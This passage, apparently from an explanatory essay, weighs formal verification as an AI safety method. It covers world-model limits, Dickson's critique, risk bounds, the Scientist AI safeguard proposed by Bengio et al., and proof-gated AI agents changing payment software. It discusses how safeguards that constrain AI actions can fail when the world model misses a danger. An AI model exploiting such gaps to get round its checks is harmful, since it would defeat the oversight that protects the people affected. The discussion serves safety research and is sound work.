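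The approach also lets engineers read and dispute the assumptions in the world model, which they can't do with billions of weights. The model doesn't have to predict the world exactly, because a cautious upper limit is enough. If nobody knows the pump's exact rate but everyone agrees that no more than 5 liters per minute can enter the tank from any source, the plan is still safe, because the tank will hold at most 100 liters.

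Andrew Dickson criticizes the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof gives certainty about symbols, but its conclusions apply to physical objects only as far as the world model is accurate. If rain adds another 2 liters per minute to the tank, the water reaches 60 + 8 × 6 = 108 liters and overflows, even though the original proof contains no error. Dickson points out that engineers have known about this limitation for decades.

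The problem is worst for the dangers that worry people most, such as pandemics and political manipulation. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body, and biology has no complete set of rules from which to build one. Even with perfect rules, the proof would need accurate data about the current state of the world, in more detail than anyone could collect. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it becomes dangerous, which would leave guarantees available for simple machines but not for these larger threats.

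The total risk is at most the risk within the world model plus the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If a proof limits the first to one in a million but there is a 1% chance of such an error, the upper bound on total risk is about 1%. A better world model can lower that bound, but a better proof would barely change it.

One response is to stop relying on a single world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would generate many theories that could explain the available data, weigh them by the evidence, and estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm. A safeguard could then block actions whose estimated risk is too high. In the tank example, a theory that includes rain would raise the estimate even if nobody was sure about the weather. This answers part of Dickson's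 objection, but it replaces the proof with an estimate from a trained network, which could still be wrong if none of the theories includes the real danger.

Another objection, that formal proofs take too much labor, became weaker in 2026. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and has around 500,000 lines. Hales reports that Anthropic's system generated 13 million lines in 11 days for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Con-leche shows that AI can also write working software together with a proof about it. If someone supplies a world model and a specification, finding the proof may no longer be most of the work.

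These successes all came from mathematics and software, where exact definitions exist, and even there people made mistakes in stating what they wanted to prove. None of them provides a model of a human cell or an election. Defining "safe" for a hospital or a power grid is probably harder than stating the Hodge conjecture, because there is no agreed definition for a formal one to match.

The proposal therefore looks most promising for plans that consist of software. A company could let an AI agent change its payment system only if the agent proves that no transfer can exceed the balance of the account it comes from. That specification takes a few lines, and the program's own code largely serves as the world model. The proof would still assume that the hardware and compiler work correctly, as Vosti's does. It would also not rule out payments to fraudsters, unless someone had found a way to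 define a fraudster in the specification.
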